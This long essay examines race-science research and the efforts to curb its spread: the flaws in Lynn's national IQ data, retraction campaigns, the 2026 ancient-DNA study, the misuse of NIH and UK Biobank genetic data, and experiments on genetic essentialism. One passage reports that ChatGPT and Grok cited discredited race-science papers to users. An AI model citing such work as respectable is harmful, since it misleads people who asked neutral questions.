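Editors have had the most trouble with a scientifically unsound dataset. In 2002 the British psychologist Richard Lynn and his co-author Tatu Vanhanen published what they presented as the average IQ of each of the world's countries. Lynn, who called himself a "scientific racist", kept publishing new versions until shortly before his death in 2023.

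Many of the averages came from samples that could not represent a country. The figure for Angola came from 19 people in a malaria study, and the figure for Eritrea from children in orphanages. Even a random sample of 19 would leave an average uncertain by about 7 points in either direction (1.96 × 15/√19), and these samples were not random. In 2010 the statistician Jelte Wicherts and colleagues reviewed the research on sub-Saharan Africa and got an average of about 82 by British norms, while Lynn and Vanhanen had put it below 70. They found that Lynn had chosen his studies unsystematically. David Becker, who later edited the database, addressed some of the problems, and Warne (2022) considers the database improved. Wicherts told Retraction Watch that Becker's version still had many of the original flaws.

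Researchers kept using the figures despite published criticism. An article published by LSE (2023) complained that dozens of academic papers had relied on them, even after a scholarly society had sent a warning to some editors. One researcher, who has since stopped using the figures, told Retraction Watch anonymously that academics in developing countries are often far from these debates and under pressure to publish.

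Rebecca Sear, a psychologist at Brunel University of London, therefore asked journals to retract the papers. She thinks each unretracted paper makes it easier for the next author to use the figures. Retraction Watch's *Meet the researcher aiming to halt use of ‘fundamentally flawed’ database* reports that by November 2025 she had listed 174 studies that used the data and had written to 18 journals. Two papers had been withdrawn, and most of the other editors had ignored or dismissed her.

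One of the two papers, by Christopher Eppig and colleagues, appeared in *Proceedings of the Royal Society B* in 2010. It argued that infectious disease lowers a country's average IQ because a child's body cannot easily fight infections and build a brain at the same time. That explanation is environmental and doesn't support hereditarians, but it still treated Lynn's figures as real. Retraction Watch's *Do some IQ data need a ‘public health warning?’* (2024) quotes the editors, who found the criticisms of the data convincing. They also wrote that they had considered "potential harms" from portraying some populations as below normal intelligence. A spokesperson later gave only the scientific reasons. Those reasons were sufficient under the journal's own policy, and the editors made it easier to call the decision political by also citing harm.

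Christopher Hassall and Thomas Sherratt had reanalysed the same data in 2011 to demonstrate a statistical method. They did not want to lose a sound method, and they had got much the same result from international school tests. But they knew that other researchers cited their paper as evidence about IQ and disease. Sherratt suggested a correction that every reader of the paper would see, as a "public health warning". That seems a sensible remedy when the data are bad but the rest of the paper is useful.

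*Aporia*, the magazine that published Kirkegaard's remark, objects that campaigners call Lynn's work white supremacist although he ranked East Asian countries highest. This is a fair point about the label, but 19 malaria patients are still not a representative sample of Angola. *Aporia* also credits the campaign with the retraction of a paper by the German psychologist Heiner Rindermann. That paper is not one of the two Sear mentions.

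Elsevier, which publishes more than 100 of Lynn's papers, has the largest decision to make. Samorodnitsky, Bird and colleagues (2024) report in *Journals that published Richard Lynn's racist 'research' articles should retract them* that one Elsevier journal gave him a special issue in 2012, and that its contributors presented him with a ceremonial sword at a London dinner. In December 2024 Elsevier told *The Guardian* that it was reviewing his work. About a year later it said that outside scientists were helping to establish a consensus on the database's flaws and that the review was "nearing completion". As of late 2026, Elsevier does not appear to have announced a result.

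Meanwhile Elsevier had appointed new editors to its journal *Intelligence*, apparently without asking the editorial board, and many members resigned. Rindermann protested in *The unfortunate appointment process for the editorship of the journal Intelligence*. *Aporia* suspects a connection with the Lynn review but offers no proof. Researchers in the field then founded a rival journal, *Intelligence & Cognitive Abilities*. Its editors encourage authors to register their plans in advance and share their data, which distinguishes it from *Mankind Quarterly*. Authors who dislike one publisher's rules can easily find another, which limits what any single publisher can achieve.

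### Whether retraction reduces citation

Research on retraction in general suggests that fewer scientists cite a paper once it is retracted, but most of those who do seem unaware of the retraction. Furman, Jensen and Murray (2012), in *Governing Knowledge in the Scientific Community*, compared retracted biomedical papers with similar papers and found that retraction cut later citations by well over half. Hsiao and Schneider (2021), in *Continued use of retracted papers*, examined about 13,000 passages that cited papers after their retraction, and found that only about 5 per cent mentioned it.

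Nobody seems to have measured the effect on Lynn's database, and retracting two of 174 studies could hardly have changed much. The other paper that Sear got retracted, on electromagnetic radiation and gender inequality, had been cited only twice. Retracting Lynn's own papers would be a better test, because every later study depends on them.

Retraction probably has even less effect outside science. Activists use the figures in online propaganda, according to the *Guardian* report that the Center for Genetics and Society reproduces. A map of national IQs on social media has no retraction notice attached, and someone who already believes that scientists hide the truth may take a retraction as confirmation. Retraction is still worth doing because it can stop researchers from using the data in good faith, as the anonymous researcher did.

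### The ancient-DNA study of 2026

*Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia*, by Ali Akbari, David Reich and colleagues, raises a harder problem because its data are good and its authors included a warning. They looked for gene variants that had become steadily more or less common over time, by more than migration and chance would explain. They then used polygenic scores to test whether variants linked to the same trait in living people had changed in frequency in the same direction.

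| Trait that the score predicts today | Change in average score over 10,000 years, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Darker skin | −1.80 |
| Body fat | −1.04 |
| Household income | +1.12 |
| Walking pace | +0.87 |
| Intelligence test results | +0.74 |
| Schizophrenia | −0.74 |
| Years of schooling | +0.63 |

The authors guarded against false signals by correcting for ancestry. Height, which had misled earlier teams, showed an enormous trend before the correction and no clear trend afterwards. For years of schooling, they found the same signal using effect sizes from East Asian studies, which cannot contain the same ancestry bias. Effect sizes from family studies gave a trend in the same direction, but the evidence was weak (p-values between 0.016 and 0.029) because those samples are small.

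The rise of 0.74 standard deviations refers to the spread of the score, so it does not mean a rise of 11 IQ points (0.74 × 15). If the score explains 5 per cent of the variation in test results among living people, its correlation with those results is √0.05, or about 0.22, and the rise predicts a gain of about 2.5 points (0.22 × 0.74 × 15). Even this figure assumes modern upbringing and schools. The score also misses many relevant variants, so the real genetic change could be larger or smaller.

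The abstract follows its claim about cognition with the caveat that the effects come from industrialised societies, and that their relation to whatever was useful in the past "remains unclear". The paper gives the reasons near its end. Nobody in a preliterate society could have taken an intelligence test or earned a household income. The variants that raise these scores also overlap heavily with variants that lower the risk factors for type 2 diabetes, so selection may have acted on metabolism. The trend can also reverse, as it did in Iceland, where the score for schooling fell over the past century.

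The caveat did not prevent misuse. The 2024 preprint had almost the same caveat in its abstract, that the ancient trait was unknown, and Kirkegaard still made his remark about "duller" hunter-gatherers within nine days. As Anthropology.net points out, most of the paper concerns gene frequencies and statistical method, but he picked up the sentence on cognition. Nobody seems to have made a similar claim about hunter-gatherers' walking pace, although that score rose more than the one for cognition.

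Different wording might have helped other readers. The authors could have mentioned the overlap with diabetes in the abstract, which would have given journalists another explanation as well as a warning. They could also have stated that the scores cannot show how well ancient people would have done on a test. That would have directly contradicted Kirkegaard, and a reporter or teacher could have quoted it.

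A change to one figure might have mattered more. The published chart for intelligence uses coloured circles to mark the average scores of hunter-gatherers, early farmers and steppe herders, beside a trend line adjusted for ancestry, so anyone can make Kirkegaard's comparison at a glance. The authors could have left the circles out of the charts for behavioural traits without weakening their argument, which depends on the adjusted trend.

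Leaving out the result altogether would have been a mistake. The team tested 563 sets of genetic associations, and hiding the awkward results would have misled readers about the findings. It also wouldn't have worked, because outsiders could have calculated the missing trend from the team's released estimates for 9.7 million variants. They could then have accused Reich's laboratory of a cover-up, with some justification.

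### Self-censorship and the judgement of harm

It is hard to know how often scientists leave such results out. The best survey is *Taboos and Self-Censorship Among U.S. Psychology Professors* (Clark, Fjeldmark and colleagues, 2024), which asked 470 professors in 2021 about ten contentious claims, including that genes contribute to racial differences in test scores. For every claim, some professors were completely certain it was true and others were completely certain it was false. Professors who were more confident that the claims were true reported more self-censorship, and tenured professors were as afraid of the consequences as untenured ones.

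If that pattern is general, scientists disagree more than the public debate suggests. But the survey covered psychologists, few of whom work in genetics, and people who feel silenced may have been more likely to reply. It also measured how confident psychologists were in certain claims, which isn't evidence that the claims are true. The survey's lead author, Cory Clark, had herself withdrawn a paper in 2020, with her co-authors, after what Warne calls an uproar. The paper was about religion and crime and used Lynn's national IQs.

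Most of the professors rejected moral concerns as a reason to suppress research. Younger, more left-wing and female professors were generally less tolerant of controversial work. An editor's age and politics might therefore affect decisions about harm, which strengthens the complaint that the *Nature Human Behaviour* criteria are too vague.

Claims that research is being suppressed also need checking. Some people on social media cite a German study from about ten years ago as proof that scientists sabotage intelligence research because the trait is heritable. Masaryk University's *Are scientists sabotaging intelligence research?* (2026) reports that the psychologist Hynek Cígler traced the study's apparent evidence to a flaw in its method.

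People may also be bad at predicting harm. For *Harm Hypervigilance in Public Reactions to Scientific Evidence* (2023), Clark and other colleagues showed 1,865 American adults summaries of controversial findings. Some participants said how they would react, for example by supporting a helpful or a harmful policy, and others guessed how people would react. The guesses were too pessimistic, even when the researchers paid for accuracy. Participants who overestimated the harm more were also more willing to censor the research.

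Editors might make the same mistake, but the experiment did not test them. It measured what ordinary people said they would do after reading a summary. A survey of average reactions would not have detected one reader among millions, such as the Buffalo gunman.

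## Control of access to genetic data, 2007 to 2026

Organisations that hold genetic data can act before a study is done, unlike journal editors, by deciding who may analyse the data. Through controlled access, the NIH releases data only to approved applicants, for a stated purpose and under a signed agreement. It has approved more than 92,000 requests for access since 2007.

The NIH also wants scientists to share data widely. Derrington's *Open Science, Counterscience, and the Limits of Trust* explains that researchers who collect large amounts of genetic data with federal money generally have to deposit them in an NIH repository. They first remove names and other identifiers. Thousands of scientists can then use data that one team collected, but the families who gave their DNA will never meet most of those scientists.

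### How the NIH grants access

McIntire (2026), in *Genetic Data From Over 20,000 U.S. Children Misused for ‘Race Science’*, an investigation for *The New York Times*, describes the rules for applicants. Together with Derrington's account, it gives roughly this procedure:

1. A tenure-track professor or senior scientist applies, with authorisation from their institution.
2. The applicant explains what they plan to do with the data, and promises to use them responsibly and to avoid stigmatising research.
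3. The NIH compares the plan with its guidelines and with any limits the original team set to respect the participants' consent. It can refuse.
4. If the NIH learns of a breach, it can suspend the researcher's access and order them to destroy the data.

Some of these rules cover security, meaning who holds the data, which computers it is kept on, and whether it can be copied elsewhere. Others cover purpose, meaning which questions a researcher may use the data to answer.

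The NIH policy on stigmatising research is a control on what the data is used for. It discourages work that could promote "negative stereotypes" or cause "social detriment", partly because of the history of eugenics. Like the *Nature Human Behaviour* guidance, this wording leaves a lot to the judgement of whoever interprets it. The policy also depends on applicants' honesty, because the NIH has to decide before the research is done and has little to go on except the application.

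### The Pesta case

In 2018 Bryan Pesta, a management professor at Cleveland State University, was working with a group who wanted to study race and intelligence. The group included Emil Kirkegaard, Jordan Lasker (who writes online as Crémieux) and John Fuerst, a graduate student. Pesta had the kind of university post that the NIH required for access to its genetic data. A foundation that he and Fuerst set up received tens of thousands of dollars from the Pioneer Fund, whose first president was Harry Laughlin.

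The group wanted the Philadelphia Neurodevelopmental Cohort, which held DNA, brain scans and test results from about 9,500 children. They didn't expect the NIH to approve a study of race. In March 2018 Fuerst suggested in an email that asking about sex differences would be "a sneaky way" to get the data. Pesta applied the next month, saying he was researching differences between men and women in brain size and cognitive ability, and the NIH approved the request. He later sent updates on further research he wanted to do, but according to court records none explicitly described the group's real aim.

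Kirkegaard advised Pesta to use the same method for other datasets. He wrote that they could get away with a lot if they masked a study "with usual medical terms". These emails became public because Pesta sued his university. Pesta denies misleading the NIH and says he wanted to help Black Americans by finding the cause of the gap in test scores.

He and Fuerst analysed the data on a computer in Pesta's home. In August 2019 the four men published a paper in *Psych*, an online journal that Pesta edited. They reported that among people of mixed race, those with more European ancestry scored higher on cognitive tests, and concluded that genes were probably the reason.

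But ancestry is also correlated with living conditions, which the group could barely control for. The only measure of social position in the data was the parents' education, and families with equally educated parents can still differ in income.

The data also lacked the children's skin colour, which could affect how other people treated them. Pesta therefore uploaded their genetic data, without NIH approval, to a foreign laboratory's website that predicts skin, hair and eye colour from 41 variants. The prediction was also a poor substitute, since it can't show how teachers or neighbours treated a child.

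In September 2019 the NIH ordered Pesta to stop all work with the Philadelphia data and began investigating him. About a year later, while still investigating him, it approved his request for a second dataset, from the Adolescent Brain Cognitive Development (ABCD) Study, which was following more than 11,000 children for a decade. To recruit families, the study had used a cartoon of a Black child who was glad that scientists were keeping her information safe. McIntire asked the NIH why it had approved the request, but it did not answer.

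In 2021 the NIH found that Pesta had misused the Philadelphia data. It suspended his access to its repositories for three years, the most severe penalty it had ever imposed. Cleveland State fired him in 2022. He sued, claiming that the university had punished him for his opinions, but a federal judge ruled that it had fired him "because of his own misconduct" with the data. An appeals court upheld the ruling in November 2025.

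### Why the ban could not recall the data

When the NIH suspended Pesta, he had not yet published anything from the ABCD data on children. Despite the suspension, members of the group had produced at least 16 papers from the data by January 2026, including some that ranked ethnic groups by IQ.

Suspending an account stops new downloads but doesn't delete copies that people already have. Pesta told his university that he had destroyed the data, but he couldn't say for certain whether Fuerst had made a copy. The NIH could put pressure on Pesta through his employer, but Fuerst, Kirkegaard and Lasker had no NIH access for it to suspend.

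Published results are even harder to withdraw, because people can reuse them without the original data. Pesta, Kirkegaard and Fuerst cited their own earlier analyses in new papers suggesting that Black people earn less because they are less intelligent. In April 2025, a writer cited one of these papers in an article on the newsletter platform Substack, and an online magazine with tens of thousands of readers picked up the article.

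The charts spread most widely. In June 2025 Elon Musk invited users of his social network X to post politically incorrect "divisive facts". Lasker replied that white people have bigger brains than Black people and attached a chart that listed the ABCD Study as its source. His post received 670,000 views. In 2023 Fuerst had used samples of children to rank dozens of ethnic groups. He had only 24 Vietnamese children and 17 Pacific Islanders, too few to rank either group reliably. Richard Lynn's figure for Angola, based on 19 people, had the same problem.

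Chatbots have brought the papers to people who weren't looking for race science. ChatGPT and Grok, the chatbot on X, cited some of them when users asked about race and intelligence. Grok referred X users to the research more than two dozen times in the first weeks of January 2026. Someone who asks a neutral question may take the citation to mean the work is respectable, and is unlikely to know how the researchers got the data. Nobody seems to have measured how many users believed what they read.

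### How often the rules fail

McIntire found at least 63 occasions since 2007 when somebody improperly released data from the NIH's genetic repositories, used them for an unapproved purpose or left them open to theft. There were more than 92,000 approvals, so this is about 7 incidents per 10,000 approvals. Few of the 63 can have involved race science, since the count also includes cases of careless security.

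The true rate is probably higher. In April 2025 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that the NIH lacked the resources to monitor all the downloads and "may be missing violations that go unreported by researchers". If the NIH learns of one violation in ten, the true rate is about 7 in 1,000.

Pesta's case suggests why the NIH would miss some misuse. The group published its analyses, and critics such as the geneticist Kevin Bird complained. But in one email Kirkegaard pointed out that data would be useful even for analyses they never published, because these would "allow us to validate our beliefs privately". The NIH would have had little chance of noticing unpublished analyses. The leaders of the ABCD Study also depended on outsiders. According to the study's *Letter to ABCD Participants and Parents*, they learned of the misuse when a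 concerned researcher told them about posts on social media.

Even rare violations can do a lot of damage, because one approval may be enough for a small group to write papers for years. But very few applicants were known to have broken the rules, which matters when judging new restrictions that affect everyone.

### UK Biobank and the disputed claims of 2024

UK Biobank holds DNA, health records and test results from 500,000 British volunteers. It has been open to researchers since 2012 and accepts applications from universities and companies around the world for health-related research in the public interest. UK Biobank's *Oversight Committee Report* (2026) describes the original procedure. Staff checked that applicants were genuine researchers, and the applicants' institutions then signed a contract, usually for three years. The researchers could download the data, without names or addresses,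 but had to keep it secure, share it with nobody else and delete it at the end.

Under this procedure, UK Biobank denied Kirkegaard and his colleagues official access because they were not "bona fide" researchers. It judged who they were, so it did not have to rely on their stated plans. But such a check can't stop an approved researcher from passing on the data.

In October 2024 the campaign group Hope Not Hate and *The Guardian* reported that this might have happened. Hope Not Hate's *Access to UK Biobank* (2024) quotes undercover recordings from the previous autumn. A colleague of Kirkegaard's, who writes as Simon Wright, told him, "I've already got the data downloaded". Kirkegaard told an undercover reporter that his group got such datasets only when an academic "gives them to us under the table".

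UK Biobank called the *Guardian* article "highly misleading and irresponsible". It said that it had never approved any of the people named, and that a search of the internet and the dark web had found no sign of its data. It thought the men were probably discussing summary data, which anyone may download. They had mentioned a type of file that UK Biobank doesn't use, and Kirkegaard had previously claimed to have access while he was still trying to get it.

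One detail in the recordings does not fit this explanation. Wright mentioned a column headed "EID", the code UK Biobank gives each volunteer. Summary data describe the whole sample and have no row for each person, so a file with that column would not be summary data. But Wright may have been boasting or confused, and UK Biobank says *The Guardian* refused to share the full recording. The evidence does not settle whether the group had the data.

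UK Biobank was right that it had never approved the men, but the allegation was that somebody else had given them the data. Pesta had done much the same with the NIH's data. UK Biobank also knew less about its old downloads than its confident reply suggested. As of June 2026, about 700 institutions whose contracts had ended had not confirmed deleting the data.

Hope Not Hate also complained about the purpose for which data was used. In 2023 UK Biobank had given access to Heliospect, an American company whose founder also created a service that predicts the IQ of embryos. UK Biobank said that using the data for embryo screening in the United States was "entirely consistent" with its conditions. Yet UK Biobank bans "so-called 'race science'", on the grounds that findings should not perpetuate stereotypes about groups. A rule about purpose can therefore exclude one controversial use of genetics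 and permit another.

### Data for sale

By the time of the *Guardian* report, UK Biobank was replacing downloads with analysis on its own online platform. From mid-2024, new projects could use the data only there, with a few exceptions. The platform gives UK Biobank much more control than downloads did, because a banned researcher who has no copy of the data can't continue the analysis.

But researchers have to download their results to publish them, so UK Biobank still allowed this after it had blocked downloads of its original files. No system checked whether a file labelled as results actually contained a row for every volunteer.

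On 14 April 2026 an anonymous researcher, presumably in China, warned UK Biobank that its data were for sale on Xianyu, an online marketplace owned by Alibaba. Staff found more than 160 listings that mentioned UK Biobank. Most offered data that were already public or help with analysis, but three appeared to offer records of individual volunteers, including one that advertised records of all 500,000.

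At one Chinese hospital, a postgraduate had logged in with a colleague's details, altered the data to get it off the platform, and offered it for sale. A temporary employee at another hospital had done something similar. UK Biobank could not fully explain the third listing, and it had to rely on the hospitals' own accounts. Alibaba removed the listings, and UK Biobank believes nobody bought the data. The expert who reviewed the incident thought UK Biobank might never have found out without the anonymous warning.

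On 23 April UK Biobank closed the platform to everyone. It decided not to reopen until it had an "airlock", a checkpoint where staff or software inspect each file before it leaves the platform. The airlock could let through a table of averages but would block a table with a row for each volunteer. Checking files by hand would take more than 80 full-time staff, so UK Biobank is buying an automated system, which it expects to introduce in early 2027.

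The closure was hard on researchers who had done nothing wrong. UK Biobank emailed 28,582 of them to say that it expected to reopen the platform in early May. Some replied that they would now miss deadlines for theses and funded projects. UK Biobank later extended every project by six months, according to its *Re-opening the UKB-RAP*. In October an outside security firm approved the platform, but in mid-November UK Biobank was still waiting for the government and health-data authorities, according to *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026), a report by the Chinese financial news outlet Caixin. The University of Manchester's *UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting* (2026), a notice for a meeting on 16 December, describes a staged reopening.

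UK Biobank wrote to every participant it could reach, unlike the leaders of the ABCD Study, who had decided against telling families about the race research. The leaders feared upsetting the children, many of whom belonged to the groups that the papers disparaged, and they didn't want to publicise the papers. Several families learned about the research from *The New York Times* and said that the scientists should have told them.

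UK Biobank's experience suggests that telling participants about misuse of their data leads fewer of them to withdraw than the ABCD leaders feared. By 22 May 2026, 158 of about 425,000 reachable participants had confirmed their withdrawal, or roughly 1 in 2,700. Participants' main complaint was that they had heard the news from the media first. The comparison is imperfect, because learning that somebody tried to sell your data is different from learning that somebody used it to call your family unintelligent.

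The ABCD leaders also reassured families that no names or addresses had got out. That addressed privacy but not the harm in this case, because Pesta's group compared racial groups and had no need to know who any child was.

### Tighter security in the United States

After the misuse, the NIH moved the ABCD data to a new system with stricter entry conditions. Applicants must belong to an accredited institution, take training in responsible use and pass a test. The system also excludes anyone who has misused data before, which is tougher than Pesta's three-year ban. But training would not have stopped Pesta, who understood the rules well enough to get around them. In 2024 a researcher in China obtained ABCD data by faking a position at an American university. The NIH says it has since made changes to prevent this from happening again.

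The most expensive new condition is NIST SP 800-171, a security standard that the National Institute of Standards and Technology wrote for computers that handle sensitive government information. Michelman (2026), in *New NIH security rules for genomic data sets are slowing research*, reports that Andrew Lynn, who studies brain development at the University of Louisville, wanted to use ABCD brain scans and questionnaires in spring 2025, but no genetic data. The standard applied to all ABCD data, and his university had no computers that met it. His group lost access for two months before it found a limited, temporary solution.

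In December 2025 the NIH (2025) proposed to control access to much more data. Its draft policy would cover all the research on human data that it funds. Scientists could share the kinds of data listed in the draft, including genetic data, personal health data and scans of the head, only through controlled access, unless participants had explicitly agreed to open sharing and the risk was very low, or a law or treaty provided for it. Every repository would have to review requests in advance, confirm each applicant's identity, restrict sharing with certain foreign countries and meet a security standard such as NIST SP 800-171.

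NIH's *Compiled Public Comments on the Request for Information* (2026) contains 142 responses. Lucina Uddin of the University of California, Los Angeles, wrote that scientists at poorer institutions cannot readily meet the standard, so it effectively prevents sharing. Susan Tapert, a leader of the ABCD Study, supported protecting participants but called the blanket requirement "disproportionately burdensome". She argued that the standard was designed for information that could affect national security, and that most NIH data carry no names. The NIH does not appear to have issued a final version by early December 2026.

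Tapert's objection is persuasive where race science is concerned. The standard would rule out a home computer like Pesta's if someone checked for compliance, but it mainly protects against intruders. The draft reflects the government's worry about foreign access and mentions "group harm" only as a reason to consider protecting data not already on its list.

Stronger security and closer attention to purpose would have stopped different things:

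| Incident | Secure platform with checks on exported files | Check on purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Pesta's 2019 paper | Would not have stopped it, since averages and correlations may leave | Could have stopped it only by exposing a false application |
| New analyses after Pesta's ban | Would have stopped them, since the group would have had no copy | Could have stopped them if the NIH had taken its open investigation into account |
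| False university post, 2024 | Would have limited the damage, though only an identity check could keep the person out | Would not have helped |
| UK Biobank exports, 2026 | Should have stopped them | Would not have helped, since the projects had approval |

A platform could also keep a record of each analysis. This would help control what the data is used for, but staff would have to read the records and compare them with the approved plan.

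### Whether limits on purpose are censorship

Limits on what genetic data may be used for are much more controversial than protecting it from theft, which few people object to in principle. In a 2024 law article, Adam Candeub, who later became the top lawyer at the Federal Communications Commission, compared the NIH's policy on stigmatising research to the persecution of Galileo. He argued that a liberal society should support the search for truth even when the results are uncomfortable.

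James Lee, the first author of the 2018 education study, made a more practical complaint in 2022, writing that the NIH was withholding an important database from scientists whose work might enter "forbidden territory". Jerrard (2026), in *The Activist Veto*, a newsletter of the conservative National Association of Scholars, quotes Lee's argument that intelligence and education are themselves risk factors for many diseases, so refusing data to people who study them holds up the medical research that participants volunteered for.

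Candeub's comparison is weak, because the NIH refused to hand over people's genetic data for a use they hadn't agreed to, and did not forbid anyone to hold or publish an opinion. Families in the ABCD Study told McIntire that they would never have taken part if they had known about such a use. Researchers also could not have found the truth that Candeub wants in the data, because nobody can separate the effects of genes from those of environment when comparing racial groups.

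Lee's complaint is harder to answer, because the NIH controls so much of the data that a refusal can end an honest project, and a vague rule about stigma may discourage useful work on education or mental illness. The Hastings Center group's narrower standard would meet most of his objection, because it calls only for extra care in studies within one group and would let him study education and disease.

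The Petrie-Flom Center's *It's Time to Safeguard Genomic Data* calls for stricter checks on what the data will be used for, audits, and extra protection for children's DNA, because children cannot agree to a lifetime of unknown uses. Derrington also wants stronger protection but warns that any system that judges whether a research question is appropriate is open to bias and "political change".

The NIH has already shown that she is right. Within weeks of Trump's return to office in 2025, it revised the access guidelines for one large genetic database and removed skin colour, ancestry and ethnicity from their description of stigmatising research. So the NIH deliberately loosened a control in the same year that it tightened its security. Limits based on what participants agreed to when they joined would be harder for a new government to rewrite. But consent forms can be vague too, and UK Biobank's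 wording, "health-related research in the public interest", was broad enough to cover embryo screening.

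## Experiments on disclaimers, explanations and teaching

Controlled access can't help with findings that are already public. For those, geneticists have mostly relied on cautions in abstracts, FAQ documents and statements from scientific societies, assuming that people who understand a result better will draw fewer wrong conclusions from it. Political scientists, psychologists and education researchers have tested parts of that assumption by randomly assigning people to read or learn different things.

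Most of these experiments measure genetic essentialism, the belief that genes fix what people or groups are like. Cheung, Schmalor and Heine (2021), in *The role of genetic essentialism and genetics knowledge in support for eugenics*, found that people with stronger essentialist beliefs were more likely to support eugenic policies. This is a correlation, so weakening the belief would not necessarily weaken the support.

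### How a claim about one trait spreads to others

In August 2013 the political scientist Alexandre Morin-Chassé paid 1,413 American adults to read one of three real news articles. One reported the discovery of a "liberal gene", and another linked a gene to credit-card debt. The control group read about a gene for breast cancer. He then asked everyone how much genes influence 14 characteristics, on a scale from 0 to 100 per cent. No such percentage exists for an individual, but the answers show what people believe. Morin-Chassé (2015), in *Quand la politique et la génétique se rencontrent*, reports these results among others:

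| Characteristic | Average answer in the control group | Change after the "liberal gene" article | Change after the debt article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit-card debt | 7% | +2 | +17 |
| Being liberal or conservative | 11% | +11 | +4 |
| Gambling addiction | 30% | +5 | +6 |
| Violent behaviour | 35% | +5 | +5 |
| Mathematical ability | 44% | +5 | +8 |
| Intelligence | 57% | +3 (may be chance) | +4 |
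| Height | 86% | +2 (may be chance) | +1 (may be chance) |

Readers mostly accepted the article's claims about the trait it covered. But they also raised their estimates of genetic influence for gambling, violence and mathematics, which neither article had mentioned. Morin-Chassé's explanation is that people roughly rank traits by how genetic they think they are, with height near the top and debt near the bottom. If they read that debt is more genetic than they thought, they move the traits in the middle up as well. Height stays where it was because it is already near the top.

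Some of the beliefs that spread in this way may be true. Genes do contribute to alcoholism, for example, but readers had learned nothing about alcoholism from an article on debt. The finding is a problem for anyone writing a caution, because a careful paragraph about one trait may not affect what readers conclude about another.

News about medical genetics seems to have less effect on people's beliefs about other traits. Morin-Chassé describes a 2010 experiment in which 235 people read about sensitivity to salt. Those who read that it was genetic saw a larger role for genes in salt sensitivity, but not in 11 other health problems.

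### Whether a caution stops it

In January 2013, Morin-Chassé and James Fowler ran an experiment that came close to testing an FAQ document. It was later published as *Behavioral Genetics, Population Genetics, and Genetic Essentialism* (2020). They showed 965 American adults an article in question-and-answer form. The control group read an interview about Facebook, and the other three groups read versions of an interview with Peter Loewen, who studies genes and voting.

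The cautious version was shortened from a real interview with Loewen. He explained that genes are rarely deterministic and that people's surroundings affect them too. When the interviewer asked whether genes could explain why India is a democracy and China is not, he replied, "Absolutely not." In the second version, the experimenters replaced his remark about surroundings with a claim that genes explain 50 to 70 per cent of the differences in voting behaviour. In the third, they kept the remark about surroundings but changed his answer about India and China to "It probably does", a claim much like Nicholas Wade's. They told participants about the changes afterwards.

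Participants then rated how true various statements were, from 1 to 7. The table shows how far each group's average was above the control group's.

| Version | Intelligence is strongly genetic | Genes explain behaviour | Average of 11 statements about genes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | +0.11 (may be chance) | +0.26 (may be chance) | +0.14 (may be chance) |
| High heritability | +0.28 | +0.29 | +0.26 |
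| Differences between populations | +0.38 | +0.49 | +0.27 |

Morin-Chassé's conclusion that it may be possible to report this research without causing people to overgeneralise gives the caution too much credit. On behaviour, the cautious version raised belief almost as much as the high-heritability version (0.26 against 0.29), and its effect narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.059). The experiment also had no version that gave the same findings without caution, so how much the caution contributed is unknown.

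The clearest result was that readers who read that genes probably explain differences between countries were more convinced that *intelligence* is genetic than readers of the cautious version (p = 0.043). All the effects were small, though. The largest on the intelligence question, 0.38 points, is about a quarter of a standard deviation.

Changing only a headline may do even less. In a 2001 experiment that Morin-Chassé also describes, 97 students read the same article on diabetes under more or less deterministic headlines. The headlines made no significant difference, but a sample that small could easily have missed a modest effect.

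None of these experiments used an FAQ or a scientific figure redrawn to make it harder to misuse, so the evidence for both measures is indirect. The cautious interview is the closest to an FAQ, but it was much shorter than the 27-page FAQ on the education study and gave fewer reasons. The FAQ's extra reasons might persuade more people, or fewer people might read them because the document is so long.

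### How readers' politics change the effect

Presentation may affect attitudes as well as beliefs. In *Scientific supremacy* (2023), Nam and Sawyer found in two experiments that news presenting genes as the direct cause of poor health or bad behaviour can worsen readers' attitudes to other racial groups. By contrast, an experiment in *Exploring people's thoughts about the causes of ethnic stereotypes* (2021), by Schmalor, Cheung and Heine, found that reading about the genetic similarity of human populations made people less inclined to explain ethnic stereotypes by genes.

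Averages like these can hide opposite reactions. In *Discord Over DNA* (2017), Morin-Chassé, Elizabeth Suhay and Toby Jayaratne used a survey and an experiment with representative samples to study how Americans respond to being told that race has no genetic basis. After receiving this message, liberals became less likely to attribute racial inequality to genes, while conservatives became more likely to do so.

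The three researchers attribute this to motivated reasoning, in which people judge evidence by whether they like what follows from it. If discrimination causes racial inequality, the government has a reason to act, but if genes cause it, government programmes look futile. A conservative who dislikes such programmes may mentally argue against the message and end up more convinced of the genetic explanation.

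Earlier researchers had found such backfiring only in a minority of cases, so the result needs replicating. If it holds, the professional societies' message that "race is a social construct" could backfire too, because it is much the same as the one tested.

In *Do genetic ancestry tests increase racial essentialism?*, a randomised trial with 794 participants, taking a personal DNA test had no effect on essentialism on average. Scores started at about 0.47 and moved by no more than 0.006 in either group. But the changes differed according to how much participants already knew about genetics.

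### Lessons that made essentialism worse

Brian Donovan, an education researcher who worked at the non-profit BSCS Science Learning, has run most of the classroom trials. He first asked whether ordinary biology lessons were part of the problem. American textbooks often explain inheritance using diseases caused by a single gene, and mention that sickle-cell anaemia is more common in Black people and cystic fibrosis in white people.

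In Donovan's first trial, 43 eighth-graders at a private school in San Francisco read about how common genetic diseases are, but only some of them were given texts that used racial terms. Donovan (2022) recalls that those pupils agreed significantly more with essentialist statements about race. He then ran a second trial with 86 pupils at public high schools. According to a later summary by Donovan et al., trials published between 2014 and 2017 showed that such lessons can lead pupils to infer that races differ in intelligence for genetic reasons. The lessons also affected pupils' support for policies against racial inequality in education.

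The textbook statements about disease are accurate as averages, but pupils apparently generalise from one disease to beliefs about race in general, much as Morin-Chassé's readers generalised from debt to violence.

### What Donovan's pupils learned instead

Donovan next tried to reverse the effect. BSCS Science Learning's *New BSCS Research Shows Genetics Education Could Reduce Racial Biases* (2019) describes a trial in which he assigned 166 pupils in grades 8 and 9 to spend a week learning about either human genetic variation or variation in climate. The genetics lessons reduced racial bias. *Genomics Literacy Matters* (2020), a trial with 721 high-school pupils, found that those who already understood more genomics gave up more of their essentialist beliefs, which may explain why the same lesson works better for some people.

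The largest classroom trial is that of Donovan, Weindling and colleagues (2024), in *Humane genomics education can reduce racism*, which *Science* published. Their course, which they call humane genomics, has three main ideas:

1. About 0.1 per cent of the human genome varies between people. Roughly 95 per cent of that variation is within geographic populations and 5 per cent between them. Most of the part between them consists of common variants that are merely more frequent in some places.
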